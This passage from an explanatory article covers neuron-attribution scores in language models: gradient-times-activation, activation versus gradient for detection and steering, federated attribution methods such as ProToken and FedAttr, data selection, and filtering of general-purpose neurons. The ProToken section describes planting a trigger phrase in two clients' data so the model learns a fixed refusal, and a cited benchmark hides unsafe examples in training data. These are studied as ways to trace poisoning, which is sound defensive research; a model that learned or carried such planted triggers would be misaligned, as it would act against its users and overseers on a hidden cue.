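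The gradient alone explained more than twice as many prompts as activation alone, but far fewer than the product of the two. A likely reason it falls short of the product is that the gradient alone selects nearly silent neurons, like C in the earlier example, which can't help a group pass the necessity test.

The choice of target mattered much less than whether the score used a gradient. Using the token that came next in the text lowered the share by about one percentage point, perhaps because the model sometimes gives that token a low probability. Using the margin between the top two log-probabilities lowered it slightly more. This margin is a logit difference, so it misses neurons that raise both tokens' logits equally relative to the rest of the vocabulary. These figures compare how useful the targets are for finding groups, and the rankings could still differ considerably on a single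 prompt.

The tests somewhat favour gradient-times-activation, the best-performing score, because it estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which is what the tests do. This may also be why multiplying the gradient by standardised activations worked slightly worse, since these measure distance from the neuron's average instead of from zero. Even with the best score, around 90% of prompts remained unexplained, so the comparison is limited to predictions for which the method can find a small group of responsible neurons.

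The groups from the full run fit the football example. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 groups by function. Topic groups, which promote vocabulary about subjects such as football or abstract algebra, made up 9.0% of them but accounted for only 3.0% of the prompts that labelled groups explained. Grammar groups made up 2.9% of the groups and accounted for 15.3% of those prompts. These figures are consistent with topic neurons seldom determining the next token, but they don't include how often those neurons were active without having any effect, and some labels may be wrong.

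### Recovering known arithmetic neurons

Shilov and colleagues also checked whether the score finds neurons whose function was already known. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that perform base-10 addition, both in ordinary sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. They found these neurons by first learning which directions in the model's activations determine the answer, then selecting neurons whose output vectors align with those directions.

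For each type of question, Shilov and colleagues averaged the magnitude of the gradient-times-activation score over 256 prompts and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18:

| Prompts | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

Forty neurons drawn at random from the layer's 14,336 would include, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons, so the score is clearly much better than chance at identifying them. The increase from 61% to 93% is partly due to the size of the lists, since 15 neurons fit into 40 places more easily than 28 do.

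The score still missed 11 of the 28 addition neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by the direction of their output vectors, so some of the 28 may point in the right direction but contribute little on these prompts, in which case a low score is correct. Others may matter a lot for a few sums but score low when averaged over 256. In some cases, the straight-line estimate may be too low. Finding out would require ablating the missed neurons.

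The top 40 for addition also contains 23 neurons that aren't on the reference list. They could be false positives, or they could be needed for something else, such as making the model answer with a number. The check supports using the score to find candidates for further testing, but a top-40 list may be incomplete or include irrelevant neurons.

Some arithmetic neurons can't appear on the list because the scores cover only the final position. In "2+5=", neurons that process the 2 and the 5 may act at earlier tokens. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses groups that operate across several positions.

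### When activation is the better signal

So far, relevance has meant an effect on the output. Activation may be the better signal when a researcher wants to know whether a concept is present in a text. The football neuron does little to explain the token "the", but its activation is good evidence that the article is about football. Multiplying that activation by a near-zero gradient discards the evidence.

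Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested intervention and detection separately on 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They worked with directions in the residual stream and in the models' weights, not with individual neurons, and they didn't test the product of activation and gradient, so their results apply to neuron scores only by analogy.

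Each of Drechsel and Herbold's tasks provides contexts with a correct next word and an alternative that differs in one concept, such as "he" and "she" for gender. In another task, the model reads "As Carl and Maria left the consulate, Carl gave a fridge to", where the correct word is "Maria" and the alternative is "Carl". For each concept, they built a direction from one of three signals: the activations of the residual stream, the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. In the simplest version, they subtracted the signal for the alternative word from the signal for the correct word and averaged over many examples. They also trained a small encoder-decoder on each signal, making six methods in total.

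The detection score measures how well a direction separates examples of the concept from neutral text and, where the task has them, from rival concepts. It is the lowest of several measures, so a method can't offset a weakness on one with a strength on another. The intervention score is the average of two changes in the probability of the target word, one from adding the direction to the activations or weights to strengthen the concept, and the other from subtracting it to weaken the concept. Interventions were allowed only if they kept a measure of general language modelling at 99% or more of its original value.

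On average, activations gave the best detection and gradients gave the strongest interventions. Some results for Mistral-7B show how large the difference can be. Each cell gives the detection score out of 100, then the average change in the target's probability in percentage points. All directions here are averaged differences.

| Task | Activations | Activation gradients | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
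| Who receives the gift | 100.0 / 0.6 | 99.0 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 42.3 |
| Which value belongs to a key | 100.0 / 17.5 | 97.0 / 46.3 | 100.0 / 45.6 |
| Language of the text | 91.4 / 0.4 | 52.0 / 0.5 | 58.7 / 1.2 |
| Gender | 99.7 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 25.4 | 100.0 / 24.9 |

The gift task resembles the problem of active but irrelevant neurons. The activation direction separates "Maria" from "Carl" perfectly, yet adding it to the model hardly changes the name it predicts. In the language task, activations are far better at detection, but no method changes the output much. Gender is an exception because the activation direction also produces the strongest intervention there.

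Drechsel and Herbold also trained logistic classifiers on the activations for five of the models and eight of the tasks. These classifiers detected concepts slightly better than the averaged differences did, but adding their weight vectors to the activations had a negligible effect on many tasks. In Qwen-3.5-2B, for example, the classifier for countries had a perfect detection score, but adding its weight vector changed the target's probability by only 0.3 percentage points.

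Across all models and tasks, interventions based on activation gradients were about twice as strong as those based on activations, although both methods add a vector to the same residual stream. This advantage depends on choosing a suitable layer. It largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers together, whereas weight gradients kept their advantage.

Part of the difference may come from measuring activations and gradients at different positions. Before the model reads "he" or "she", its activations are the same whichever word follows, so there is no activation difference to average. Drechsel and Herbold therefore recorded activations after inserting the word, but took gradients from the position just before it. Detection is easier once the word is part of the input, but a direction computed from those later activations may be less suited to influencing whether the model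 predicts the word.

They could examine this only indirectly, with features from sparse autoencoders, which don't require a contrast between two words. Selecting these features before the word instead of after it raised the average intervention from 5.0 to 7.5 percentage points, still far below the gradient methods. They conclude that timing explains only part of the advantage of gradients. They recommend using averaged activations to detect a concept and averaged activation gradients, at a selected layer, to steer the model.

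## Tracing a generated token to the training that shaped it

The scores so far explain an output by the activity inside the model on one prompt. That activity depends on the model's weights, which depend on training. If several organisations trained the model together, one might want to know whose training led to a particular response. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) answers this question with a score closely related to gradient-times-activation.

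### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose six hospitals want a model that answers medical questions but can't share patient records. A server sends the current model to each hospital, called a client. Each client trains its copy on its own records and sends back the new weights. The server averages the six sets of weights and sends out the result for the next round. Federated averaging, the most common rule, counts each client's weights in proportion to its number of training examples.

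Suppose the averaged model refuses to answer a reasonable question about migraine treatment. The hospitals want to know which client's training produced the refusal, because that client may have corrupted data or may be sabotaging the model. The same information could help them reward clients whose data improved the model. The server can't search the training data, which never leaves the hospitals, but it has each client's weights.

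### How ProToken scores a client

ProToken computes a score for each client while the averaged model generates its response:

1. Run the averaged model on the text so far and choose the token with the highest logit. Save the input to each of a few selected layers.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to the output of each selected layer.
3. For each client, run the client's version of each selected layer on the saved input, so that all clients' layers process the same numbers.
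4. Take the inner product of the client's output and the gradient, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products.
5. Add up the results over the selected layers, append the token to the text and repeat. A client's total over all tokens is its score for the response.
6. Apply softmax to the clients' scores to turn them into probabilities, and name the client with the highest one as the source.

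The following example has one layer with two output coordinates. The gradient is (2, 0), so the logit is sensitive only to the first coordinate.

| | Layer output | Length of output | Inner product with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 |
| Client 2 | (0, 6) | 6 | 0 |

Client 2's output is much larger, but all of it lies in a coordinate that doesn't affect the logit. Ranking by size puts client 2 first, whereas the inner product gives client 1 a probability of 88% after softmax.

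The selected layers are the last feed-forward matrix and the matrix that combines the attention heads' results, in each of the last few transformer layers. Gill and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of these matrices' outputs, which are the vectors that each block adds to the residual stream. These differ from the feed-forward neurons discussed so far, so the earlier argument for treating single neurons as meaningful units doesn't apply to them. This doesn't affect a client's score, because rotating the output and the gradient together leaves their inner product unchanged.

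For the averaged model, a feed-forward layer's score is the sum of the gradient-times-activation scores of all its neurons. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each scaled by that neuron's activation. Its inner product with the gradient is therefore the sum of each activation times the inner product of that neuron's output vector with the gradient. This second factor is the gradient with respect to the activation, since a neuron influences the logit only through its output vector.

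To score a client, ProToken keeps the averaged model's activations and replaces only the output vectors with the client's. It can therefore detect changes to what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but not changes to when the neuron is active. If a client made an existing refusal neuron respond to a new phrase only by changing the neuron's input weights, it would get no credit at that layer. ProToken misses changes to attention patterns for the same reason. Training usually changes all of these matrices together, so the client may still score highly, but this isn't guaranteed.

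The target is also a raw logit, so it has the ambiguity described earlier. A client can receive credit for raising every logit equally, even though this doesn't change any probabilities.

### What the clients share cancels out

A language model knows a great deal before federated training begins, so a response may owe more to pre-training than to any client. ProToken partly deals with this because the selected layers are linear. Write W₀ for a layer's weights at the start of the round, Δᵢ for the change that client i made to them, x for the layer's input and g for the gradient. Then

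score of client i = (W₀x) · g + (Δᵢx) · g

The first term is the same for every client, so it cancels when one client's score is subtracted from another's, and softmax depends only on these differences. If W₀ contributes (10, 0) to both outputs in the example above, they become (11, 1) and (10, 6). The scores rise to 22 and 20, but client 1's probability is still 88%. Any identical change that all clients made during the round also cancels.

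The lengths of the outputs, by contrast, are now 11.0 and 11.7, so client 2's lead has shrunk from more than fourfold to about 6%. A comparison by size can thus depend heavily on knowledge that all clients share.

Linearity also means that the client scores account for the whole score of the averaged model. If ρᵢ is client i's weight in the average, the averaged layer's output is the sum of the clients' outputs, each multiplied by ρᵢ, and therefore

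score of the averaged model = Σ ρᵢ × (score of client i)

With two equally weighted clients, the original outputs (1, 1) and (0, 6) average to (0.5, 3.5). The inner product of this average with (2, 0) is 1, which is the average of the two clients' separate inner products, 2 and 0. The equation is exact for one linear layer with a fixed input and gradient, but it would fail if the layer included a nonlinear function.

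Cancelling W₀ has a serious drawback, because W₀ is the pre-trained model only in the first round. In round 10, it is the average from round 9, which contains whatever the clients taught the model in the first nine rounds. All of this cancels, leaving only the differences between the clients' latest updates. If a client taught the model a false fact in round 3 and didn't take part in round 10, the round-10 comparison gives that client no score.

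*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) deals with the same carry-over. It tries to find clients that trained on documents without permission. The documents' owner marks them in advance, either with a statistical pattern in word choice or with invented facts, such as a made-up person's birth year. A detector then measures how strongly a model reproduces the mark. After a few rounds the shared model also reproduces the mark, so testing each client's model directly flagged more than 57% of innocent clients.

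FedAttr applies the detector to the shared model with and without a client's update, takes the difference, and combines the differences over all rounds. It found every offending client within five rounds and flagged no innocent ones. Because it compares each client with a threshold, it can flag several clients or none, whereas ProToken always ranks one client first, even if the response came entirely from pre-training.

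A ProToken probability close to 1 may reflect a long response rather than strong evidence, because small differences between clients add up over the response before softmax exponentiates them. If one of two clients leads by 0.1 per token, its probability is 88% after 20 tokens and 99.995% after 100.

ProToken's client score also leaves out the client's weight in the average, ρᵢ. A hospital with 1% of the data can outrank one with 99%, although its update hardly changed the model. Multiplying the whole score by ρᵢ would be worse, because the shared term would no longer cancel. A shared score of 20 would become 18 for a client with a weight of 0.9 and 2 for one with a weight of 0.1. Only the client's own change should be weighted, which gives ρᵢ × (Δᵢx) · g. This is a linear estimate of how much the logit would fall if the client's update were ablated, meaning that the client had returned the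 layer unchanged. In the ProToken experiments all clients had equal amounts of data, so the omission made no difference there.

ProToken needs each client's weights, which many federated systems deliberately hide. Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates from a group of clients. Zhang and colleagues estimate a single client's update by taking the sum for a random group that includes the client, subtracting the sum for a random group that doesn't, and averaging the differences over several pairs of groups. The other clients' updates cancel on average but leave some noise. ProToken as described has no such step, so it wouldn't run on a system with secure aggregation, even though it never uses the clients' data.

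### Testing attribution with planted responses

Nobody knows which hospital is responsible for an ordinary medical answer, so Gill and colleagues created responses with a known source. In the training data of two of the six clients, they added an odd trigger phrase to prompts and replaced the answers with a fixed refusal. If the averaged model later gives this refusal in response to the trigger, it must have learned this from those two clients. An attribution counts as correct if it ranks either of them first.

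The experiments tested four models with 270 million to 1 billion parameters (Gemma 3, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2) on medicine, finance, mathematics and coding, for 16 combinations. Each client had 2,048 training examples, and training lasted ten rounds. Average accuracy was 98.62%, with a range of 40% to 100%. Choosing a client at random would be right one time in three, because two of the six clients count as correct. Accuracy improved quickly after the first round or two, when the models had barely learned the planted response, and then levelled off.

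These results are well above chance, but the test sets are small. Each combination used five test prompts, so 40% is two correct attributions out of five. If the average covers every combination in every round, it represents 800 attributions with 11 errors. The effective sample is much smaller than 800, because the prompts for a combination share a trigger, a response and client models.

A larger test had 55 clients, 25 of which had the planted response. Each client had 200 coding examples, and ten randomly chosen clients took part in each of 15 rounds. Accuracy was 92.00% for Gemma and 95.24% for Qwen, so ProToken still works when the participants change from round to round. This test was easier than the smaller one in one respect, because a random choice would be right about 45% of the time.

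### Removing the gradient

To find out how much the gradient helps, Gill and colleagues also ranked clients by the magnitude of their layer outputs alone. They used the models from round 10, scored one layer at a time with 20 test prompts per layer, and averaged the accuracy over all layers:

| | Mean accuracy | Range over 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| With gradient | 66.34% | 55.0–83.33% |
| Without gradient | 35.71% | 22.94–56.20% |
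| Random choice | 33.3% | |

They interpret the 35.71% as a sign that activations provide a meaningful signal even without the gradient. This interpretation is generous, because the average is only about two percentage points above chance and the worst combination is well below it. Accuracy with the gradient is twice the chance level.

Neither figure is comparable with the 98.62% from the main test, which combined several late layers. These averages include early layers, each used alone to identify the client.

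The result agrees with the earlier evidence against activation-only scores, and it comes from a controlled comparison of the same clients, layers and responses. But it may overstate the value of filtering out irrelevant activity. If the version without the gradient measured the size of each client's whole output, the part that all clients share also no longer cancelled out when they were compared. Ranking clients by the size of Δᵢx would separate the two effects, because it removes the shared part without using a gradient. If this ranking did much better than 35.71%, the loss of cancellation would explain part of the gap.

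The evidence for concentrating on late layers is weaker. Gill and colleagues argue that later layers contain more task-specific knowledge, and that tracking every weight is infeasible because 1 billion parameters, five clients and 100 tokens require 500 billion computations. But generating the response already uses each weight about once per token, so this is only about five times the work of generation. When they increased the number of layers ProToken used from the last three to nearly all, its time on the 18-layer Gemma model rose from 1.10 to 1.42 seconds. Accuracy was 100% for all four models at every setting, on five prompts each. A few late layers are evidently enough for planted responses, but since accuracy was already perfect with those, the test can't show whether adding early layers helps or hurts.

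### Do planted responses represent ordinary knowledge?

A planted refusal is about as easy to trace as any response. Only two clients trained on it, it is unrelated to the other clients' data, and the model is unlikely to have associated it with the trigger before training. A fact about migraines is harder to trace because it may appear in all six hospitals' records as well as in the pre-training data. Most of the fact's contribution would then cancel, and small differences between the latest updates would decide which client ranks first. If all six hospitals taught the fact equally well, no single hospital is the correct answer.

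Related work suggests that tracing becomes harder when the rest of the data resembles the target. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested methods that trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples instead of clients. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked all of them by their estimated influence on unsafe outputs. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses to unsafe requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. Some results for Llama 3.1 8B are shown below, where 1 means that all unsafe examples rank above all others:

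| Method | Harmless data only | With similar safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| LESS (gradients with respect to weights) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Activation similarity, no gradient | 0.989 | 0.585 |

All three methods did much worse in the harder version, mostly because they mistook safe examples for unsafe ones. The score of Wildguard, a dedicated safety classifier, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The comparison with ProToken is loose because the three methods score examples and use gradients with respect to weights. Still, ProToken's evaluation looks more like the easier version, and its accuracy may well fall when other clients have similar data.

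Activation similarity did best here. This does not contradict the ProToken result, because the task here is to recognise examples that resemble a known type, and Drechsel and Herbold found that activations are often better than gradients at detecting what a text contains.

A better test of ProToken would give each client its own invented facts, written in the style of the surrounding data, and give some facts to several clients. The FedAttr experiments come closer to this by using made-up birth years, but they identify clients that trained on marked documents, not the source of a given response.

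### TraceFL, the predecessor for classifiers

ProToken grew out of *TraceFL*, a method for models that choose from a fixed set of labels. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) take the gradient of the averaged model's prediction with respect to each active neuron and multiply it by a client's part of the neuron's weighted input, which they compute from the client's weights and its share of the training data. They then add up the products over all neurons, giving less importance to earlier layers because they consider those noisier.

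Their tests covered image and text classifiers, including ResNet and BERT, with up to 1,000 clients. TraceFL's accuracy was about 99%, but the criterion was lenient because the top client only had to have training examples with the predicted label. Several clients may meet this criterion, so the accuracy expected by chance depends on how the labels are distributed. Large clients are more likely to have examples of any given label. TraceFL also multiplies each client's whole contribution by its share of the data, which gives large clients more credit for shared knowledge, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A method that only favoured large clients could therefore do quite well on this test.

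Another test had a known answer because the researchers changed a label in the training data of one of ten clients. TraceFL had to find that client from the averaged model's mistakes. It succeeded 99.3% of the time on average over 18 settings, compared with 10% for a random choice. FedDebug, an earlier method that looks for a client whose activations differ from the others', averaged 32% on the image tasks, ranging from 0% to 86%. It was also faster, at 1.1 seconds against 3.7.

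FedDebug differs from TraceFL in more than the missing gradient, because it looks for an unusual client rather than the source of a particular prediction. The gap between them is therefore weaker evidence about gradients than ProToken's comparison, even though it is larger. Gill and colleagues warned that TraceFL might not apply to text generation. ProToken adds the sum over tokens, restricts the calculation to a few layers, and drops both the client's share of the data and the reduced importance of earlier layers.

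### Choosing training examples by relevance

Tracing works backward from a finished model to its training. Researchers have also used neuron scores to choose examples before training. *Support or Magnitude?* (Le, 2026) compares six ways to select 30,000 examples from a pool of about 100,000 instructions with model responses. Le trained three small models (two Qwen2 models and Llama 3.2 1B) on each selection and tested them on five benchmarks.

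The gradient-times-activation method uses the loss on the response as its target. For each feed-forward neuron, it sums activation times gradient over all tokens and takes the magnitude. It averages these magnitudes over all neurons to score each example, then selects the highest-scoring examples.

Two further methods come from a version of LRP for transformers. Both give each output coordinate of a feed-forward block a relevance score, then summarise the positive scores. Relevance magnitude is the average of these scores, and relevance support measures how many coordinates share the relevance. Support is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, so it is 4 when four coordinates have equal shares, but only about 2.6 when the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Le's relevance scores multiply the backward signal at a coordinate by the sum of all the neuron activations entering the matrix,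 instead of by the coordinate's own output, so they are not activation times gradient in the usual sense.

Le ranked the methods on every combination of model and benchmark and averaged the ranks, so lower is better. He evaluated each model after each of three passes through the data and used either the best or the mean of the three results:

| Selection method | Average rank, best result | Average rank, mean result |
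|---|---|---|
| Relevance support | 2.27 | 2.73 |
| Random | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Relevance magnitude | 2.73 | 3.07 |
| Gradient times activation | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| NAIT (activation directions) | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| Activation frequency | 3.60 | 3.73 |

Gradient times activation did worse than random selection on both best and mean results, and it came last on the mean. Relevance support came first, but its lead over random selection on the mean was only 0.14 of a rank. The mean is more trustworthy because the best result is chosen using the benchmark scores. All three models used the same random selection, so a lucky draw could have affected the whole comparison. Le leaves robustness across training runs to future work.

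Gradient times activation may have performed poorly partly because of the kinds of examples it chose. For Qwen2-1.5B, the share of mathematics examples in its selection was only 0.08 times that in the pool, while the share of general multitask examples was 3.21 times that in the pool. Its best result on the mathematics benchmark was 56.96%, compared with 60.76% for random selection, and it trailed random selection by about five percentage points on each of the other two models.

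Another, more basic reason to expect little from this score is that it estimates how strongly an example's loss depends on the currently active neurons, whereas data selection requires estimating how much training on the example would improve the model. Averaging over all neurons then discards information about which neurons matter, so two examples that depend on entirely different neurons can get the same score.

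Methods that compare examples with a target skill keep some of that information. NAIT records how activations change between the first and last tokens of reference examples, finds the main direction of change and selects training examples whose activations align with it. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used NAIT to select 10% of an instruction dataset for LLaMA-2-7B. The model's average benchmark score was 37.20 after training on this selection, compared with 36.03 after training on the full dataset and 35.69 after training on a random 10%. NAIT did not outperform random selection in Le's study, which used smaller models, a different example pool and different reference data.

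Jiao and colleagues likewise found no general advantage for gradients when they selected instruction data for Llama 3 8B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 58.4 with data selected by similarity of weight gradients, an average of 60.2 with randomly selected data, and 62.4 with data selected by a weighted form of activation similarity. They estimated that the gradient method took eleven times as much computation as random selection, and the activation method six times as much.

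## Neurons that score high on almost every prompt

Multiplying by the gradient removes the football neuron from the list for "The referee looked at", because the prediction there doesn't depend on football. It can't remove a neuron that the prediction depends on, even if most other predictions also depend on it. The 17 always-on neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside are examples. Each appears on the lists for more than 20% of prompts, compared with 0.035% for the average neuron.

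### Why the gradient keeps them

Some neurons regulate how confident the model is, and others adjust how strongly it favours common tokens. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Stolfo and colleagues on both kinds. A confidence neuron could work by adding a vector to the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to zero but that increases the divisor in the final normalisation step. This would shrink all the gaps between logits.

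Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 2 on every prompt, and each unit of activation shrinks every gap by 10% of its original size (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt and target | Gap without the neuron | Gap with the neuron | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The parents": "are" minus "is" | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| "The capital of France is": "Paris" minus "London" | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
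| "2+5=": "7" minus "8" | 7.5 | 6.0 | −1.5 |

The score equals the exact effect of ablation in all three rows, but the neuron has no particular connection to grammar, geography or arithmetic. A more accurate gradient wouldn't reveal this, because the gradient comes from one prompt, and identifying a general-purpose neuron requires comparing many. Ranking by signed score would drop this neuron because it lowers the target, but would keep a similar neuron that widened the gaps.

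Other general-purpose neurons promote common tokens. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, looked at neurons that kept scoring high when Llama-2-7B answered multiple-choice questions. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. One neuron promotes "in", "and" and "to", another promotes punctuation, and two more promote the option letters "B" and "C". Most of these neurons are near the end of the network.

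Grammar neurons are general-purpose in a weaker sense. A neuron that makes verbs plural matters in texts on any subject, but only where the model predicts a verb form. Shilov and colleagues also found many groups that control a single token, such as one that suppresses the word "fraction". These single-token groups made up 19.5% of the groups they labelled.

### Neurons that paraphrases share

An early filter compares different wordings of the same fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wanted to find the neurons that express a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They used BERT, an older model that fills in a masked word, and scored neurons by integrated gradients, with the probability of the correct word as the target. They expected some high-scoring neurons to express grammar or vocabulary instead of the fact, so they added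 a filter:

1. Write several prompts for the fact, about nine on average.
2. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that remain on more than 70% of the prompts. For each type of fact, adjust this percentage until there are two to five neurons per fact on average.

Keeping only neurons that score high across paraphrases of a prompt is meant to remove those tied to a particular sentence pattern, since neurons for the fact should score high whatever the wording. It doesn't remove general-purpose neurons, because they score high on every prompt, including every paraphrase.

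Dai and colleagues ran the same filter on an activation-only score, which shows what can get through:

| | Integrated gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

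Nearly half of a fact's activation-only neurons also belonged to a fact of a different type, even though all had passed the filter. Their average activation was 2.47 on sentences that express the fact and 2.24 on random text, so they were active almost regardless of content.

Integrated gradients selected different neurons for each type of fact, with hardly any overlap. Most of the shared neurons in the activation-only column were probably active but irrelevant, since zeroing them barely changed the answer. Including a gradient in the score removes such neurons. On these prompts in BERT, few general-purpose neurons seem to have remained that the paraphrase filter could miss.

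The filter also can't distinguish neurons that encode a fact from neurons that only promote the answer word. Every paraphrase about Ireland's capital has the same answer, so a neuron that promotes the token "Dublin" in any context passes as easily as one that connects Dublin with Ireland.

### Discounting frequent neurons

To remove general-purpose neurons, a filter has to compare prompts about different things. Chen, Dejl and Toni do this with a method called query-relevant neuron cluster attribution:

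1. Turn each question into a multiple-choice question, so that even a long answer reduces to one letter. Write three versions of the prompt and shuffle the options.
2. Score every neuron with integrated gradients, add up the scores over the three versions, and divide by the total for all neurons so that questions are comparable.
3. For each question, collect the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score. Chen and colleagues call this collection a cluster.
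4. Multiply each neuron's score by a discount that depends on how many clusters contain it.
5. Take the 20 highest discounted scores, then remove any neuron that appears in more than 30% of all clusters.

The discount is

log(number of clusters / (clusters containing the neuron + 1))

Search engines use almost the same formula, called inverse document frequency, to keep words like "the" from dominating their results. With 100 clusters, it gives these values:

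| Clusters containing the neuron | Discount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.91 |
| 10 | 2.21 |
| 30 | 1.17 |
| 80 | 0.21 |
| 99 | 0 |

A neuron in 80 clusters needs a raw score nearly 19 times as high to match a neuron in one cluster. The discount is milder for a neuron in 30 clusters, which keeps 30% of the largest multiplier. Chen and colleagues found that some frequent neurons still had high scores, so step 5 removes them outright.

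The letter neurons come partly from the multiple-choice format, since the original question has no letters. They would be hard to detect without shuffling the options. With one prompt per question and four options, "C" is the right answer about a quarter of the time, so a neuron that promotes "C" could stay under the 30% limit. With three independent shuffles, "C" is right at least once for 58% of questions, which is above the limit.

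Chen and colleagues tested the method on 552 exam questions in six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. It selected 12 to 17 neurons per question on average. They doubled these neurons' activations or set them to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Each figure in the table below is the average change on the questions for which the method selected the neurons, divided by the average change on questions from unrelated fields. A value of 1 means the neurons affect unrelated questions just as much.

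| Selection | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adapted from Dai and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Without the discount | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Without removing common neurons | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

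Both filters help, and removing common neurons makes a large difference even after the discount. On the language questions, removal raises the ratio from 10.4 to 41.2 when neurons are doubled and from 8.5 to 36.0 when they are zeroed.

However, the ratio is biased towards these filters, because they remove neurons that matter to many questions and the ratio is lower when an intervention affects other questions. A small denominator alone can also make the ratio very large. Chen and colleagues also report a more direct measure, the share of answers that an intervention changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When they zeroed neurons on the language questions, the full method changed 24.8% of answers, about half as many again as the 16.0% changed by the method adapted from Dai and colleagues. The ratio rose twentyfold, so most of its improvement probably comes from disturbing unrelated questions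 less.

The discount also depends on the pool of questions. If all the questions were about biology, a neuron for biological terms might appear in most clusters and lose nearly all of its score. With biology as one of six subjects, the same neuron would keep much more of its score.

### Contrasting matched prompts

Another approach compares two prompts that differ in one respect. The score is the one used in attribution patching, the difference in activation times the gradient. Suppose the main prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the second prompt replaces Dallas with San Francisco, and the target is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Two invented neurons show how it works:

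| Neuron | Activation, Dallas | Activation, San Francisco | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Difference × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Texas | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The confidence neuron disappears because its activation is the same on both prompts. A neuron that represents "the answer is a capital city" would disappear too, even if the model couldn't answer without it. The choice of second prompt therefore determines what is treated as general.

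An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, used these two prompts to steer the answer. The experimenter picked neurons in layer 19 by activation difference times gradient and replaced their activations on the Dallas prompt with those from the San Francisco prompt. This raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%. Changing neurons in several layers at the final position made "Sacramento" more likely than "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs, while changing random neurons had almost no effect.

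One objection is that sorting by gradient would turn up a few neurons with a large effect even in a network of random neurons, so finding them is unsurprising. The experimenter replied that many neurons with large gradients hardly differ between the two prompts and so do nothing to transfer the answer. The selected neurons' activations also peaked about twice as far from their usual level as the average neuron's, which made them easier to interpret.

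The first part of the reply describes the formula correctly, but outperforming random neurons doesn't answer the objection. A better control would be neurons with equally large gradients, or the top neurons by ordinary gradient-times-activation. The second part is somewhat circular, because selecting neurons whose activation changes a lot between prompts favours neurons with sharp peaks.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, apply the contrast to images using MiniGPT-4, a model that writes captions. They erase an object such as a bear from a photograph, fill in the background, and keep neurons whose activation was much higher with the bear present. Among these, they select neurons with a high activation times gradient for the word "bear". They therefore filter by the activation difference and then by the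 score, instead of multiplying the difference by the gradient.

Adding noise to the chosen neurons tests the selection. In one example, this changed the caption from a brown bear on a rocky outcropping to "a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping". When the neurons were chosen by an older gradient-based method, which doesn't use the erased image, noise turned the caption into a long string of Rs. The older method had evidently selected neurons that the model needs to write any caption at all. These are single examples, but they show that an intervention meant to remove one concept can ruin the whole caption if it includes general-purpose neurons.

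Comparing a neuron's activations between two prompts can miss a difference that only comparing its scores would detect. The football neuron was equally active on its two prompts, so this filter would remove it, although it mattered to "ball" and not to "the".

### Culture-general and culture-specific neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues use differences of scores in their search for cultural neurons. Their multiple-choice questions on everyday life also activate neurons for following instructions and choosing an option, so they need several filters:

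1. Score each neuron on the questions, then on the same prompts with the question text removed. Subtract the second score from the first.
2. Keep the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons.
3. Remove neurons that are in the top 1% on a reading test whose answers are country names. In one item, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back from only one, and the model has to say where he went. This requires keeping track of a country's name but no knowledge of its culture.

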